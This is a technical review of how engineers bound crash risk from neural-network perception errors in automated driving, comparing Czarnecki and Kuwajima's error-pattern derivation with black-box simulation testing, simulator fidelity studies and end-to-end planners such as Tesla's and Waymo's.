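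Within a scenario, the template uses the same three factors as the 2021 safety case: the probability that a hazardous pattern ends in a crash, the probability of the pattern, and the rate of the scenario. The scenario rate comes from field data. Engineers divide the allowed probability of the pattern among the automated driving system, the brakes, the powertrain and the power supply, and then among the components of each. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider it difficult to establish a tight limit on the crash probability, so they set that probability to one, as if every hazardous pattern ended in a crash. One level down, they likewise treat every hazardous error pattern of the detector as if it caused hazardous behaviour.

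Both choices overstate the risk. If only half of the error patterns interrupted the braking for long enough, and only a fifth of those interruptions ended in a crash, the car would crash a tenth as often as calculated. Engineers could then allow the detector ten times as many error patterns and test it on a tenth of the data.

But a measured factor of one tenth would be valid only for the detector it was measured on. If developers retrain the network so that it finds distant vehicles more reliably but still loses as many nearby ones, hazardous patterns become rarer, but a larger share of them end in a crash, so the old factor is too low. A factor of one stays valid for every detector, as long as the pattern includes every crash in the scenario. That seems worth the stricter limit for a component that developers expect to update often.

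The template leaves out some things a complete safety case needs. It has a single limit for all crashes, so engineers have to repeat the division for each severity class. It doesn't cover a car that leaves its operational design domain, or a driver who can intervene.

### Scenarios missing from the list

The sum at the top includes a remainder for crashes in scenarios the engineers overlooked. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest estimating this remainder from established scenario catalogues, such as a 2007 catalogue of pre-crash scenarios from the US road safety agency. The idea is that if a catalogue covers nearly all crashes, little risk can lie outside it.

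Suppose a catalogue covers 99.4 per cent of the crashes that human drivers report. The remaining 0.6 per cent is a share of human crashes, so it can't be used as the share of the car's crash limit to reserve for uncovered crashes. If human drivers have one reported crash per million km, the uncovered ones amount to 0.6 per 100 million km. For a car with a limit of one crash per 100 million km, they would take up 60 per cent of the limit unless the car handled those situations better than people do.

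A more serious objection is that people and automated cars crash for different reasons. A human driver rarely brakes hard for a road sign or fails to see a lorry in daylight because of its paint. Situations that people handle without thinking rarely appear in crash records, even if they are dangerous for a neural network. Broad categories also make high coverage easy to achieve. "Vehicle ahead has stopped" covers every crash into a stopped vehicle, even a kind of vehicle that no engineer has considered. A catalogue can be used to check the list of scenarios for obvious gaps, but not to quantify what the list still misses.

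Road tests can put a bound on the risk of crashes outside the listed scenarios, but a fleet would have to drive 3 billion km without such a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that they take up no more than a tenth of this limit. The template also needs a remainder within each scenario, for hazardous behaviours that the guide-word analysis missed.

### A budget for stopped vehicles

If the car is allowed one crash per 100 million km and approaches a stopped vehicle every 10 km, it makes 10 million approaches for every allowed crash. If all the allowed crashes could come from this scenario, and every hazardous pattern counts as a crash, the limit is one pattern per 10 million approaches. Engineers need about 30 million approaches without a hazardous pattern to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car meets this limit.

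A fleet would have to drive 300 million km to record 30 million approaches, the same distance it would need to test the limit directly. Rewriting a crash rate as a pattern rate therefore doesn't reduce the driving, but it does reduce the data, because engineers need only the approaches themselves. At 15 seconds each, these make 125,000 hours of recordings, compared with 6 million hours for the full distance at 50 km/h. Engineers can also replay the recordings through a retrained detector with the same sensors, provided that the developers haven't used them for training.

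The scenario can't have the whole budget, though. Suppose the engineers give it a tenth, and allow the detector half of that.

| Step | Limit |
|---|---|
| Whole car | 1 crash per 100 million km |
| A tenth for stopped vehicles | 1 crash per billion km |
| Per approach, at one every 10 km | 1 pattern per 100 million approaches |
| Half for the detector | 1 pattern per 200 million approaches |
| Clean approaches for 95% confidence | 600 million |

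The division has made the test twenty times longer, and combining the results lengthens it further. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* that the chances of error also add up. If engineers establish ten limits at 95 per cent confidence each, they can guarantee only 50 per cent confidence that all ten hold. For 95 per cent overall, each limit needs 99.5 per cent confidence, which requires 77 per cent more clean approaches.

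Splitting helps with rare scenarios. If the car meets a scenario every 100,000 km and the limit is again one crash per billion km, it may fail in one encounter out of 10,000, which engineers can show with 30,000 encounters without a failure. Encountering the scenario that often on the road would take 3 billion km, but engineers who know how often it occurs can stage it on a track or simulate it. A few scenarios are so rare that they need no test. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls into the gap ahead of their car about six times per billion hours of driving, and accept that the car won't react to it.

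Splitting the budget also lets companies work separately. A supplier can test a detector against its own limit, and the result remains valid if the carmaker changes the planner, as long as the hazardous error pattern stays the same. For a common scenario such as the stopped vehicle, this is a better reason to split the budget than any reduction in test distance.

### Other ways from component errors to crashes

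Several teams calculate crash rates from component errors without deriving error patterns. Their methods differ most in how they treat errors that persist from one frame to the next.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to the example of a car that drives at constant speed and brakes as hard as it can once it estimates that an obstacle is closer than a set distance. That distance is longer than the car needs to stop, so it receives several estimates while it can still stop in time. It crashes only if all of them are too high. Nobody knows how these errors depend on each other, but the probability that all the estimates are too high can't exceed the probability that any particular one is. Engineers therefore need to test only single frames, and the result holds even for an obstacle that the detector never finds.

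The resulting limit is very loose. Suppose the car receives at least four estimates, possibly five, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the car crashes in one approach out of 10. To argue that a car is unsafe, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume instead that the errors are independent, which gives one crash in 100,000 approaches. If the accepted crash rate lies between these two figures, we cannot tell from this evidence whether the car is safe.

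The method needs little data if the detector is good enough. In one case, the aim is to show with 90 per cent confidence that the car hits fewer than one obstacle per million km. The limits are one obstacle per 1,000 km and one wrong estimate per 1,000 frames. If the true rates are half these limits, 15,922 test frames and about 26,500 km of road observations give at least an 80 per cent chance of showing that each limit is met. A direct road test would take at least 2.3 million km. But the car in this example needs only one correct estimate, because it then brakes to a standstill. False alarms are harmless, and there is no tracker. Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe the example as simplified for teaching, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that it doesn't specify which error sequences are hazardous.

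In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculate the mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision. They multiply the rate of dangerous perception errors by the share of driving time in which such an error would cause a crash. From 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways, they estimate this share at 19.9 per cent. To match the human rate of roughly one severe crash per 100,000 hours, a car could make no more than five severe errors in that time.

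Oboril and colleagues then tested PointPillars, the lidar network that Salay and colleagues also used, on 1.4 hours of recordings. It made three severe errors that lasted 17 frames in total. They count every frame as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors per hour (they print "errors/second") and a severe crash about every 25 minutes. Counting the three events instead would give one crash every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that their model gives one error of 500 frames the same weight as 100 errors of five frames, and plan to include duration.

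The multiplication also assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Werling and colleagues report that stationary objects are harder for sensors to detect. If so, errors are more common in dangerous situations such as approaching a stopped vehicle, and the true crash rate is higher than the product.

A later model, presented in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, including Oboril and Buerkle, 2025), does include duration. It describes driving as a random sequence of states. When a hazard appears, the car may detect it in time, detect it late, or overlook it entirely. Some hazards disappear before anything happens. For fast driving between junctions, an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average before it leads to an accident or the car detects it.

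Werling and colleagues estimate the residual risk by stochastic simulation. They consider fault trees useful early in development but too coarse later, because a sensor that detects an obstacle slightly late isn't the same as one that never detects it. Their model therefore uses the distance at which each sensor first locates the obstacle accurately enough. The car starts to brake when the second of its three sensors calls for it. If the obstacle is then *d* metres away and the car brakes at a rate *a* from speed *v*, it hits the obstacle at

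*v*(impact) = √(*v*² − 2*ad*)

or stops in time if the value under the root is negative. At 15 metres per second and a braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 16.1 metres to stop. If it starts to brake 10 metres away, it hits the obstacle at 9.2 metres per second. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's template would count this simply as a crash, whereas the simulation gives it a lower probability of injury than an impact at full speed. On the other hand, a single detection distance can't represent a sensor that finds the vehicle and then loses it again, which is the case that error patterns describe best.

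In the main example, a vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane, which happens once every 50 hours. The simulation draws 100,000 random combinations of speeds, positions and sensor errors from the Bayesian network, calculates the impact for each, and averages the probability of injury. With the illustrative figures, a severe or fatal injury occurs in 5.6 out of 100,000 encounters, or 1.1 times per million hours. That is more than seven times the rate for human drivers in all scenarios combined. In the simulated crashes, the car's own speed contributes most to the risk, so the engineers limit how much faster it may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

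The published margin of error, plus or minus 1.1 in 100,000 encounters, covers only the randomness of the simulation, not errors in the network's structure or the data behind it. The number of samples also limits what the simulation can find. The safety target for this scenario allows one failure in 2 million encounters, and 100,000 ordinary samples would probably contain no failure that rare. Engineers can sample dangerous combinations more often and correct for this in the average, but they first have to know which combinations are dangerous.

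## What models add to black-box simulation testing

Engineers can also look for crashes through black-box testing. They run the software in a simulator, vary the conditions, and record and judge what the car does. They do this without a model of how the software turns inputs into outputs, and without tracing errors back through it.

The black box can be the whole car or part of it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima mention feeding artificial images to the complete system, or simulated object lists to the prediction and planning software alone. Testers can also inject errors at an interface inside the software, which is called grey-box testing. Black-box methods work well on large systems because they need no internal model, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. They suit neural networks for the same reason.

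### Three aims and a search method for each

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three aims. Let *x* be everything the tester varies during a run, such as the frames in which the detector misses the stopped vehicle. Let *f*(*x*) be the car's resulting behaviour, and let ψ be the behaviour that meets the safety requirement.

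- Falsification: find any *x* for which *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis: find the failing *x* with the highest probability *p*(*x*).
- Failure probability estimation: calculate how often *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ when each *x* occurs as often as it does on the road.

The failure probability matters most for residual risk, because numerical acceptance criteria are rates. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a tester who estimates this probability also finds failures and can identify the most likely of them.

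Falsification is usually an optimisation problem. The tester defines a function that measures how far each run was from failure, and an algorithm changes the inputs to minimise it. For example, the car that brakes for a stopped vehicle might have its braking interrupted for 1.8 seconds. If the interruption begins when the car has slowed to 10 metres per second, the car still stops 5 metres behind the vehicle. If it begins at 5 metres per second, the car stops 4 metres behind, and at 2.5 metres per second only 0.85 metres behind. An algorithm minimising this distance will concentrate on late interruptions. When it then lengthens the interruption to 2 seconds, it finds a crash. If the function recorded only whether the car crashed, all three 1.8-second runs would score the same, and the algorithm would have no basis for favouring late interruptions. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation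 through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists genetic algorithms, reinforcement learning and several other techniques for this search.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It trains a reinforcement-learning algorithm to choose a disturbance at each time step of the simulation, such as the detector missing the vehicle. The algorithm receives a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each improbable choice.

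Which crash the search identifies as likeliest depends on the probabilities the tester supplies. If the detector misses each frame independently with 10 per cent probability, every additional miss makes a sequence nine times less likely, so the likeliest crash is the one with the fewest misses. If one miss makes the next very likely, the likeliest crash may be one in which the detector never detects the vehicle again. Such searches also tend to settle on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

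Importance sampling estimates the failure probability. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they are on the road and then corrects for this:

*P*(failure) ≈ (1/*N*) × Σ *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*), summed over the failing runs

Here *N* is the number of runs, *p* the probability of a condition on the road and *q* its probability in the test. Suppose 0.1 per cent of approaches take place in thick fog (*p* = 0.001), and the car crashes only in fog, in 1 per cent of those approaches. The crash rate is then one in 100,000 approaches, so 10,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain no crashes. If half of the 10,000 runs take place in fog (*q* = 0.5), about 50 end in a crash. Fog is 500 times as common in the test as on the road, so each crash is given a weight of 1/500, and the estimate is again one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to produce 50 crashes.

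However, the tester has to know which conditions are dangerous. If the car also crashes in one of every 50,000 clear-weather approaches, for a reason nobody suspected, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 5,000 clear-weather runs will show such a crash. The estimate would then leave out two thirds of the risk. Betschinske and colleagues consider choosing the test distribution the main difficulty, especially when the conditions have many parameters.

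### What current simulators achieve

The simulator's quality limits all three searches. To test a complete car, the simulator must generate sensor data in a closed loop, where the car's actions change the next image. If the car brakes late, for example, a stopped vehicle ahead must appear closer, which a plain recording can't show.

Older simulators such as CARLA draw the scene with a game engine. Many newer ones use Gaussian splatting, which turns recordings of a real street into many soft-edged blobs of colour that a computer can render from new viewpoints. Others generate the images with a video model.

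*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared a neural network's driving on a real street with its driving in two simulated copies. The network steered a research car along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. It then drove a CARLA copy of the street, first with game-engine images and then with Gaussian splatting. It completed all three runs on the real street and all three with splatting. With game-engine images, it left the road twice and hit a car once, each time in the first quarter of the route. A tester with only those images would have reported three failures that did not occur on the real street.

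The better copy still differed from reality. The car was outside the driving corridor at 67 per cent of the recorded positions, by half a metre on average, and it steered more smoothly than on the real street. The copy also contained parked vehicles but no moving traffic.

Researchers often measure fidelity by comparing the statistics of real and simulated images. A more relevant check is to run the same driving network on both and compare the results. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for a planner's perception and planning scores. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does it for a simulator that renders camera and lidar data from one reconstruction. Two driving networks planned paths on the simulated images that differed by about 0.4 metres on average from those they planned on real images.

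Detection degraded more. UniAD, one of the networks, had a detection score of 0.380 on real images, 0.265 on images rendered from the original camera positions, and 0.242 on images rendered from 3 metres to the side. The scores on rendered images were the best among the seven simulators and reconstruction methods compared, yet even at the original positions the network lost 30 per cent of its score. Engineers who count missed detections in such images could therefore reject a detector for errors that the renderer caused.

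AETHER marks each step of a simulation as trusted or not. A step is trusted if the car's heading is within 10 degrees of the recorded heading and the car is close enough to the recorded path for the network to keep 90 per cent of the detection score it gets on images rendered from that path. The distance limit was 3 metres for UniAD and 2 metres for another network. Because the baseline images are also rendered, a trusted step isn't necessarily as good as real footage. Across four networks, 78 per cent of steps were trusted, but only 64 per cent of the collisions that were the tested car's fault happened in trusted steps, and rendering errors may have caused the rest.

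The simulated traffic affects the results even more. If the other cars repeat their recorded movements, they drive into a test car that has slowed down or left its recorded path. In 656 episodes, Li and colleagues counted 195 collisions that weren't the test car's fault, nearly all of them from behind. When the other cars could react, that number fell to 9. The number of collisions that were the test car's fault didn't change significantly. Nobody has yet tested whether the reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

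Video models work better than reconstruction-based simulators when the car strays from the recorded path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model that generates camera images in real time from a starting image and a map of lanes and road users. Close to the recorded path, its videos were about as realistic as those of a reconstruction-based simulator, and further away they were much more realistic. Four driving systems tested on 501 scenes ranked in the same order by collisions and road departures in both simulators.

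A correct ranking helps a developer choose between two networks, but it isn't enough for ISO 21448, because a simulator that tripled every crash rate would produce the same ranking. The comparison also used another simulator as its reference, not real-world driving. And because the model generates video in blocks, the driving systems could replan only every 533 milliseconds. In the stopped-vehicle example, a half-second delay lowers the limit on braking interruptions from 19 steps to 14, so this restriction alone could change the outcome.

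*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) simulates driving without images. It predicts the internal signals that the driving network would have computed from the next image and passes them to the network's later stages. This saves computing time, but the part of the network that reads images doesn't run, so the test can't directly show what that part would have missed.

### Testing the model against WISE-ADS

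Czarnecki and Kuwajima could check their model without realistic images because they injected the errors after the detector. They ran the WISE-ADS driving software in a simulator with a detailed model of the Lincoln MKZ's motion. Earlier tests had shown that the simulated car brakes much like the real one on a test track. Czarnecki and Kuwajima intercepted the messages between the detector and the tracker and removed the stopped vehicle from a chosen number of consecutive frames.

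Simulation runs first provided the braking rates, acceleration, standstill gap and reaction delays needed to fit the mathematical model to the software. The fitted model predicted that up to 7 missed frames would be safe. If the tracker has already found the vehicle, it can bridge another 9, for a total of 16. Tests then injected gaps of 23 to 27 frames at the worst moment predicted by the model, with each gap length repeated 100 times.

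| Consecutive missed frames | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 | Longest gap the model predicts to be safe |
| 23 | No collisions in 100 runs |
| 24 | Collisions in 17% of runs |
| 27 | Collisions in all runs |

They give no figures for 25 and 26 frames. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, or 54 seconds each.

The model's prediction was off by seven frames, on the safe side. Czarnecki and Kuwajima attribute this mainly to the model's assumption that the car accelerates as hard as the policy allows whenever it loses sight of the vehicle. In the simulator, the car accelerated more gently. The stopped-vehicle example suggests that this could account for the whole difference. In that example, a car that holds its speed can go without braking for 2.96 seconds before it touches the vehicle, compared with 1.97 seconds for one that accelerates. If the car also needs a second to react, the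 permissible gaps are 1.96 and 0.97 seconds, so holding speed roughly doubles the limit. In WISE-ADS, the number of frames that the tracker didn't bridge also doubled, from 7 to 14. Putting the recorded acceleration into the model would show whether it then predicts 23 frames, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima report no such check.

The seven-frame difference between the limits greatly affects the requirement on the detector. If the detector misses 10 per cent of frames independently, it misses 17 or more of 56 frames in 1 approach in 48,000, about 120,000 times as often as it misses 24 or more. For a vehicle that the detector never finds, the choice of limit makes no difference.

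The result at 23 frames is also uncertain, because the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, after 100 runs without a collision. This limit comes from the same formula that gives the distance for a test fleet. A rate near 3 per cent is plausible, given how steeply the collision rate rises from 24 to 27 frames. Showing that the rate at 23 frames is below one in a million would take about five years of computer time.

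The timing of the injected interruption is a smaller source of doubt, because a car that accelerates less than the model assumes reaches its worst moment slightly earlier. In the stopped-vehicle example, a car that holds its speed is most vulnerable at 3.4 metres per second rather than 2.5. Injecting the interruption at the moment the model predicts would therefore make the car look safe for about a tenth of a second (one frame) too long. Czarnecki and Kuwajima mention injecting gaps at different points in the approach but report results only for the predicted worst one.

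### Every sequence, but only in the model

The mathematical analysis covers far more cases than simulation can. The stopped-vehicle example has 2¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of interruptions, and the theorem that one continuous interruption is always the worst covers them all. No simulator could run more than a tiny fraction of them. Even the 56 frames that WISE-ADS needs to stop allow 7 × 10¹⁶ sequences.

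The objection is that the theorem applies to the model and not to the car. In the model, the car brakes again as soon as it detects the vehicle. Suppose a car without a tracker stops braking at once when it loses the vehicle, but needs half a second of renewed detection before it brakes again. Two short gaps in detection can then be worse than one long gap. If the detector misses five frames, finds the vehicle for five and misses it for another five, the car goes 2 seconds without braking and can hit the vehicle, although the detector has missed only 10 frames. A single gap of 10 frames would leave the car without braking for 1.5 seconds, which is harmless, and adding the delay to a single gap gives a limit of 14 missed frames.

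The tracker in WISE-ADS weakens the objection. It bridges the first nine misses of each gap, so splitting a gap in two makes nine more misses harmless and adds at most one reaction delay. A single gap is still the worst case as long as the car starts braking again within about nine frames. But this argument isn't part of the theorem, and the experiment didn't test it, because Czarnecki and Kuwajima relied on the theorem to justify leaving out intermittent gaps. The claim of complete coverage therefore holds for the model, but extending it to the real software requires checking how the software recovers from each gap.

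### Explaining a crash

A black-box search returns an input that leads to a crash. With a model, engineers can also trace how the missed detections caused the crash. They can use this causal chain in a safety case and see from the equations what to change, such as the standstill gap.

A log of the simulated crash contains the same chain, so engineers can look up, without any equations, when the track disappeared and when the brakes engaged. But the log covers only that crash. Engineers would need more runs to find out which other sequences would have the same effect, and more again to find out how the limit would move on a wet road.

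In this experiment, simulation alone would have shown Czarnecki and Kuwajima only that WISE-ADS crashes after 24 missed frames. Their model had predicted a crash after fewer, and when they looked for the reason, they found that the car's gentle acceleration protects it. A developer who later makes the car accelerate faster on clear roads therefore has reason to repeat the test.

For the question of why the network missed the vehicle, however, the model is no better than a black-box test.

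### A limit for suppliers

A hazardous error pattern also lets a supplier test its detector without the carmaker's planner and brakes. For WISE-ADS, the pattern is 24 or more misses anywhere within 56 consecutive frames.

The model may seem unnecessary to a sceptic, because the number 24 comes from grey-box simulation. The model's own limit would have been 17.

The simulator showed only that 24 consecutive misses at a particular moment can cause a crash. The supplier also needs to know how to treat 12 misses early in the approach and 12 later on. The limit's number comes from simulation, but the model provides the rule that the supplier should count all misses, consecutive or not. The 56 frames are the time the car takes to stop without interruption.

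This mixture loses some of the certainty that makes models attractive. A limit of 17 would follow deductively from the assumptions. A limit of 24 also depends on 100 runs without a collision, and is valid only for the software version tested in those runs. If the carmaker changes the tracker or the acceleration, the supplier needs a new limit, though probably not a new kind of rule.

### The runs it saves

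Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search with random error sequences would have needed "orders of magnitude" more runs to reach similar results, but they didn't run such a search.

The estimate is plausible when the comparison is with purely random sequences. If each of the 56 frames has a one-half probability of being a miss, about one sequence in a million contains 24 consecutive misses. At 54 seconds per run, a computer would take an average of 1.7 years to produce one such gap, and the gap would seldom fall at the worst moment.

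But few testers would search this way. An optimiser would soon move towards longer gaps, because they bring the car closer to the vehicle. A tester might also guess that a single gap is the worst case. Fifty-six frames contain only 1,596 different single gaps, and simulating each once takes 24 hours, which is about three times as long as the published experiment rather than thousands of times as long.

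A tester who tries only single gaps is guessing that the other cases can be skipped, whereas the theorem gives a reason to skip them. But the comparison should also count the time it takes to build and calibrate the model, which the published 7.5 hours don't include. Of the four arguments for models, this one has the weakest support. Running a good optimiser on the same software for the same 7.5 hours could settle it.

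### What black-box testing does better

Black-box tests run the actual software, including its programming errors and undocumented behaviour. The WISE-ADS simulations showed that the software tolerates longer gaps than the model predicted, and they could equally have shown that it tolerates only shorter ones. Simulations also estimate how likely a crash is, whereas the model can only show whether one is possible. In the simulator, 24 missed frames caused a crash in 17 per cent of runs.

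Simulation also covers situations that nobody can describe with a short equation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima expect simulation to be necessary when other road users behave in complex ways, when a car swerves at the limit of its grip, and when a component's logic is too complicated to work through backwards.

Simulation itself needs models of the road, the sensors and the traffic, and errors in any of them can change the result, as happened when cars drove into AETHER's test vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues considered this when they rated ten ways to shorten road tests, two of which rely at least partly on simulation. In a virtual field test, engineers convert old recordings into the data a new car's sensors would have produced and replay it through the car's software. In scenario-based testing, they run selected situations on a test track or in a simulator.

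| Criterion | Virtual field test | Scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable effect on the test distance | Positive | Neutral to positive |
| Threats to validity | Neutral | Neutral |
| Readiness for use | Negative | Neutral |
| Usable without knowledge of the system's inside | Negative | Negative to positive |

Black-box testers judge only inputs and outputs, but they still need the complete software to simulate the whole car, and a supplier may not hand it over. On a test track they need only the car, which is why scenario-based testing has a wide range in the last row.

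Betschinske and colleagues rated the virtual field test poorly on readiness because the only account of a working conversion they found was a 2021 company press release. They found no published method for showing that converted data are a valid substitute. Rendering has improved since their 2025 ratings, but UniAD's lower detection score on AETHER's images shows that the problem remains.

In de Gelder and colleagues' method for scenario-based testing, engineers list the scenarios in the operational design domain, estimate how often each occurs per hour, simulate the car in them and add up the expected failures. But there is no accepted threshold for how complete the list must be. Engineers also have to assume that a car that is safe at two neighbouring test values is safe between them, which isn't always true. A model can help with the second problem because its equations cover every speed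 in a range, not just the simulated ones.

### Combining the two

Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend using both models and black-box simulation. For simple manoeuvres such as braking behind a stopped vehicle, engineers can derive the hazardous error pattern from equations and check it with a few hundred simulations. For a complicated junction, they can search for hazardous behaviour in the simulator and use the model only for the components they understand. Software can then look for a rule that separates the error sequences that ended in a crash from those that didn't. This technique, called specification mining, approximates the hazardous error pattern without a backward derivation, but it offers no guarantee.

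Falsification can test the model's claims. The tester uses an optimiser to search for a crash with fewer than 24 misses in 56 frames, allowing any arrangement of the misses. Starting the search with two or three short gaps would address the doubt about reaction delays. One counterexample would show that the limit is wrong. If a long search finds none, it becomes more credible that the theorem holds for the real software, though this is still not proven.

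Another combination, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe, deals with the detector. Dreossi and colleagues first run the conventional software with perfect perception to find which situations matter. For those situations, they then generate images that the network gets wrong, and search among these images for a sequence that causes a crash. This avoids running the computationally intensive image search on situations in which an error would be harmless.

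Testers can also use the model to decide where to concentrate importance sampling. For WISE-ADS, the model predicts that only approaches with at least 17 misses can end in a crash. If the detector misses 10 per cent of frames independently, 1 approach in 48,000 has that many misses. Engineers can simulate only these approaches and multiply the share that crashes by 1/48,000 to estimate the overall crash rate. A thousand such runs take 15 hours. If none ends in a crash, they support an upper limit of one crash in 16 million approaches at 95 per cent confidence. Ordinary sampling would need 48 million runs to support the same limit, which would take about 80 years on the same computer.

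For a real detector, engineers would have to take the frequency and timing of misses from recordings, because misses are rarely independent, and allow for uncertainty in that frequency. The share of hazardous patterns that end in a crash would apply only to the detector and software they tested. But they could use this measured share in the safety case instead of assuming that every hazardous pattern ends in a crash.

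## Systems in which learned parts also plan

In WISE-ADS, a neural network detects objects and conventional software plans the response. Many newer systems use learned components for planning too. An end-to-end network takes in sensor data and outputs a planned path or steering and braking commands. Developers train the whole network together on recorded driving. A vision-language-action model is a driving network that also handles text, so it can produce an explanation along with the path. Czarnecki and Kuwajima designed their backward derivation for systems that mix AI-based and conventional components, and they acknowledge that it doesn't work for systems made up mainly of neural networks.

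### What the derivation needs

Engineers could translate "19 interrupted steps" into "19 missed detections" for two reasons. First, the detector outputs a quantity with a clear meaning, the distance to the vehicle ahead, so a tester can measure the true distance and mark each frame as right or wrong. Second, engineers can write down what the tracker and planner do with any sequence of distances.

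Suppose a developer replaces the distance with 256 learned numbers per frame, called a latent representation, and replaces the tracker and planner with a second network that takes them as input. If the 113th number is 0.7 in one frame and 0.2 in the next, an analyst cannot tell which is right or count errors, because there is no true value to compare them with.

The weakest precondition still exists mathematically as the set of all sequences of these numbers after which the second network leaves the brakes off for at least 19 steps. But 150 frames contain 38,400 numbers, and engineers would have to find the set by working backwards through a neural network, the step at which the earlier derivation stopped. Even if they succeeded, they couldn't express the result as a requirement about vehicles and distances.

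End-to-end training doesn't cause this problem by itself. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say the analysis still applies to systems that combine neural networks with differentiable versions of classical algorithms. An algorithm is differentiable if the training program can calculate how a small change in each value would affect the result. The formula for the required braking is differentiable during an ordinary approach, so developers can train a detector on the braking errors it causes while it still outputs a distance. The detector may learn to report vehicles as slightly closer than they are if that improves braking, but engineers can measure this error and allow for it.

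### Why a decoder doesn't restore the argument

Developers can train a second network, a decoder, to identify objects from a latent representation. It might output "vehicle at 40 metres", and testers could count the frames in which it outputs nothing. Czarnecki and Kuwajima object that decoding recovers only part of the information, so engineers still can't fully model what passes between the parts.

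The decoder's errors are hard to link to the car's behavior because the planner does not use the decoder's output. In an invented example of 10 million approaches to a stopped vehicle, the decoder produces the hazardous error pattern in ten and the car produces the hazardous braking interruption in ten, but only six approaches are in both groups. In four approaches, the decoder detects the vehicle throughout and the car still doesn't brake. In another four, the decoder loses the vehicle but the car brakes, perhaps because the planner responds to features that the decoder does not use.

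With the conventional tracker and planner, an upper limit on misses also limited the interruptions they could cause. In the hypothetical case, the car might still fail in four approaches even if developers eliminated every miss in the decoder's output. Developers can use the decoder to help investigate a failure, but they can't use its error rate as an upper limit on the car's failure rate.

### What still holds for the whole car

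According to Czarnecki and Kuwajima, the Clause 6 analysis applies to any design because a hazardous behaviour pattern describes only the car's motion. Engineers can let an end-to-end car approach a stopped vehicle and count the steps in which it should brake but doesn't.

The limit of 19 steps assumes a driving policy that brakes at the required rate whenever nothing interrupts it. But a learned planner has no written policy, so engineers have to choose a reference policy and compare the car with it. If they counted every step with less braking than the reference, they would reject a car that always brakes 5 per cent too gently, even though this shortfall is harmless in the example. They could instead tolerate a shortfall of 10 per cent and use the corresponding limit of 16 steps. They would also have to check that the car never accelerates harder than the model assumes.

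The test takes much longer when a learned part also plans. Engineers can replay recorded approaches through a new detector, but a learned planner chooses the car's movements, so testing it requires real driving or a closed-loop simulator. If the limit is one crash per 100 million km and stopped vehicles are allotted a tenth of it, as in the earlier budget, the test needs about 300 million crash-free approaches. At 15 seconds each, that is 1.25 million hours, and the count restarts whenever developers retrain the network.

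### How companies build their systems

Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a driver-assistance design with separate stages. Low-level perception processes the raw data from cameras, radar and lidar, and high-level perception interprets the results as objects and scenes. In their hands-off system, low-level perception judges the lane boundaries and the shape of the road to decide whether the system may engage. They use a cause tree to trace a wrong decision back to a problem in the network's training. The backward derivation could go back just as far, because people can define a lane boundary. It would also show how long the judgement may be wrong before the car becomes dangerous.

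Tesla uses a single network. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI, said the network takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next action, with no explicit step for detecting vehicles. Developers can prompt it to output objects, traffic lights or an explanation in words, which Elluswamy said gives "some guarantees" of safety. He said only the control actions matter in the car and "everything else is auxiliary". If so, the extra outputs have the same weakness as a decoder, and the derivation cannot go beyond the car's behaviour.

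A perception module can give the planner an object list with a probability for each object, which would partly address Elluswamy's reason for giving up separate modules. He called the interface between perception and planning ill-defined and said it can lose critical information, such as how uncertain the perception is. Without probabilities, a detector that is 45 per cent sure of a stopped vehicle 100 metres away has to report either a vehicle or nothing, whereas a network could pass on the doubt and let the car slow down a little. Adding probabilities would reduce this loss and keep an interface engineers can analyse, because they can state what each probability means.

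Waymo's design lies in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines the sensor data, another that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a third that plans the path. The components exchange learned features, and Waymo trains them together. The system also outputs a readable list of objects and a description of the road. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that engineers can check whether the first component finds every object it should. This check is useful, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the crash rate, because the planner also uses the learned features.

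Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects pure end-to-end driving because people can't easily tell how such a system reaches its decisions. Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes this layer as "AI-based", so engineers can't work backwards through it as they could through ordinary software that reads an object list. According to the 2025 post, the component that plans the path also outputs signals for checking it. If that component misses a vehicle, the check could miss it too, and neither post explains how Waymo guards against this.

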